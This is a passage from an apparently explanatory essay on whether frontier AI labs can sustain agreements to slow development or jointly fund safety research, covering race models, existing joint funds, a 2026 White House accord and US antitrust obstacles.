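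Secrecy weakens the threat because a firm that hides its internal models until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, with a cap on how dangerous racing can become, restraint is possible only if the delay before the rival responds is short enough. The paper suggests that evaluators working inside the labs, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten that delay. A voluntary pledge on speed fails in Gan's race model, but the labs in that model choose one speed for the whole period and can't react to cheating.

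The firms can't affect how fast the safety threshold advances, so these results concern agreements about pace rather than funding. In the model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. With *g* at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. If shared funding sped up alignment research, an agreement to fund more might help labs agree to go slower. The model has only two firms, so it doesn't test whether five could sustain restraint.

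### What the labs have set up

The labs already have two joint sources of money for outside research and one recent agreement on conduct.

| Arrangement | Companies involved | Money for shared research | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Over $10 million at launch in 2023 | Voluntary |
| Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute | Backers include Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and OpenAI | £15 million at launch in 2025; $7.5 million from OpenAI in 2026 | Voluntary |
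| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None among its commitments | No penalties |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, has a fund that pays for independent research on the risks of frontier models. Philanthropists provided part of the initial funding. The Forum's members also have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, but Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that they have disclosed very little about how it works.

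Four of the Forum's members (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published nearly all the safety papers counted in the *AI Safety Index*, so the Forum mostly brings together companies that already contribute. That makes it easier for members to agree to match each other's contributions, but it leaves out the developers that contribute least.

These sums are tiny compared with the labs' budgets. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $7.6 million an hour, so it took in the opening sums of both funds combined in roughly four hours. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), 3,000 times what the AI Safety Fund started with. Neither fund appears to make one company's gift depend on another's, so a lab that gives more has no assurance that its rivals will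 do the same.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the companies that publish little, because xAI signed it. Each signatory is to have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. President Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". It mentions that laws may follow but, as Gan observes, sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

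None of the four layers requires a company to pay for research that others can use. The accord could still help indirectly, because the companies promise to meet regularly to set safety standards, and a group that keeps meeting has more to lose from a broken promise. Outside auditors could also reveal when a lab had cut its safety budget, if they looked at budgets and the companies let them report what they found. The accord doesn't require the results to be published.

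### Antitrust

American law makes some of these agreements risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

A joint research fund is among the safer agreements under antitrust law. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output. A joint pause in development could count as such an agreement, as could OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it.

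Felstead worries mainly that uncertainty about antitrust law deters labs even from collaborations that a court would allow. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' scrutiny. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead proposes new guidelines that cover safety research, an antitrust exemption like the one for sharing information about cyber threats, and a narrow, time-limited allowance for pauses tied to specific dangers. Labs can already ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan in advance.

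This evidence that antitrust law deters labs from funding research together is weak. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules, but a lab that doesn't want to pay for shared research also has a reason to blame the law. The two joint funds exist under current law, and antitrust doesn't explain why the contributions to them are so small.

There are also good reasons to be suspicious of such agreements, since they can weaken competitors' incentive to compete. Critics of slowing AI development warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms' profits. The conditions that help labs keep a funding agreement, such as a small group, regular meetings and detailed knowledge of each other's spending, can also help them keep prices high. Gan notes that the meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns for this reason, even though the accord's commitments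 are about safety controls.

A large enough funding agreement would also affect customers directly. In the budget model, two labs that moved from the equilibrium to the efficient total would cut their product spending by 10%. Customers might not think the lower risk of disaster is worth that cut. Present funds are far too small to cause this problem. Labs could give much more to outside research, and publish how much each had given, without telling each other anything about prices or product plans.
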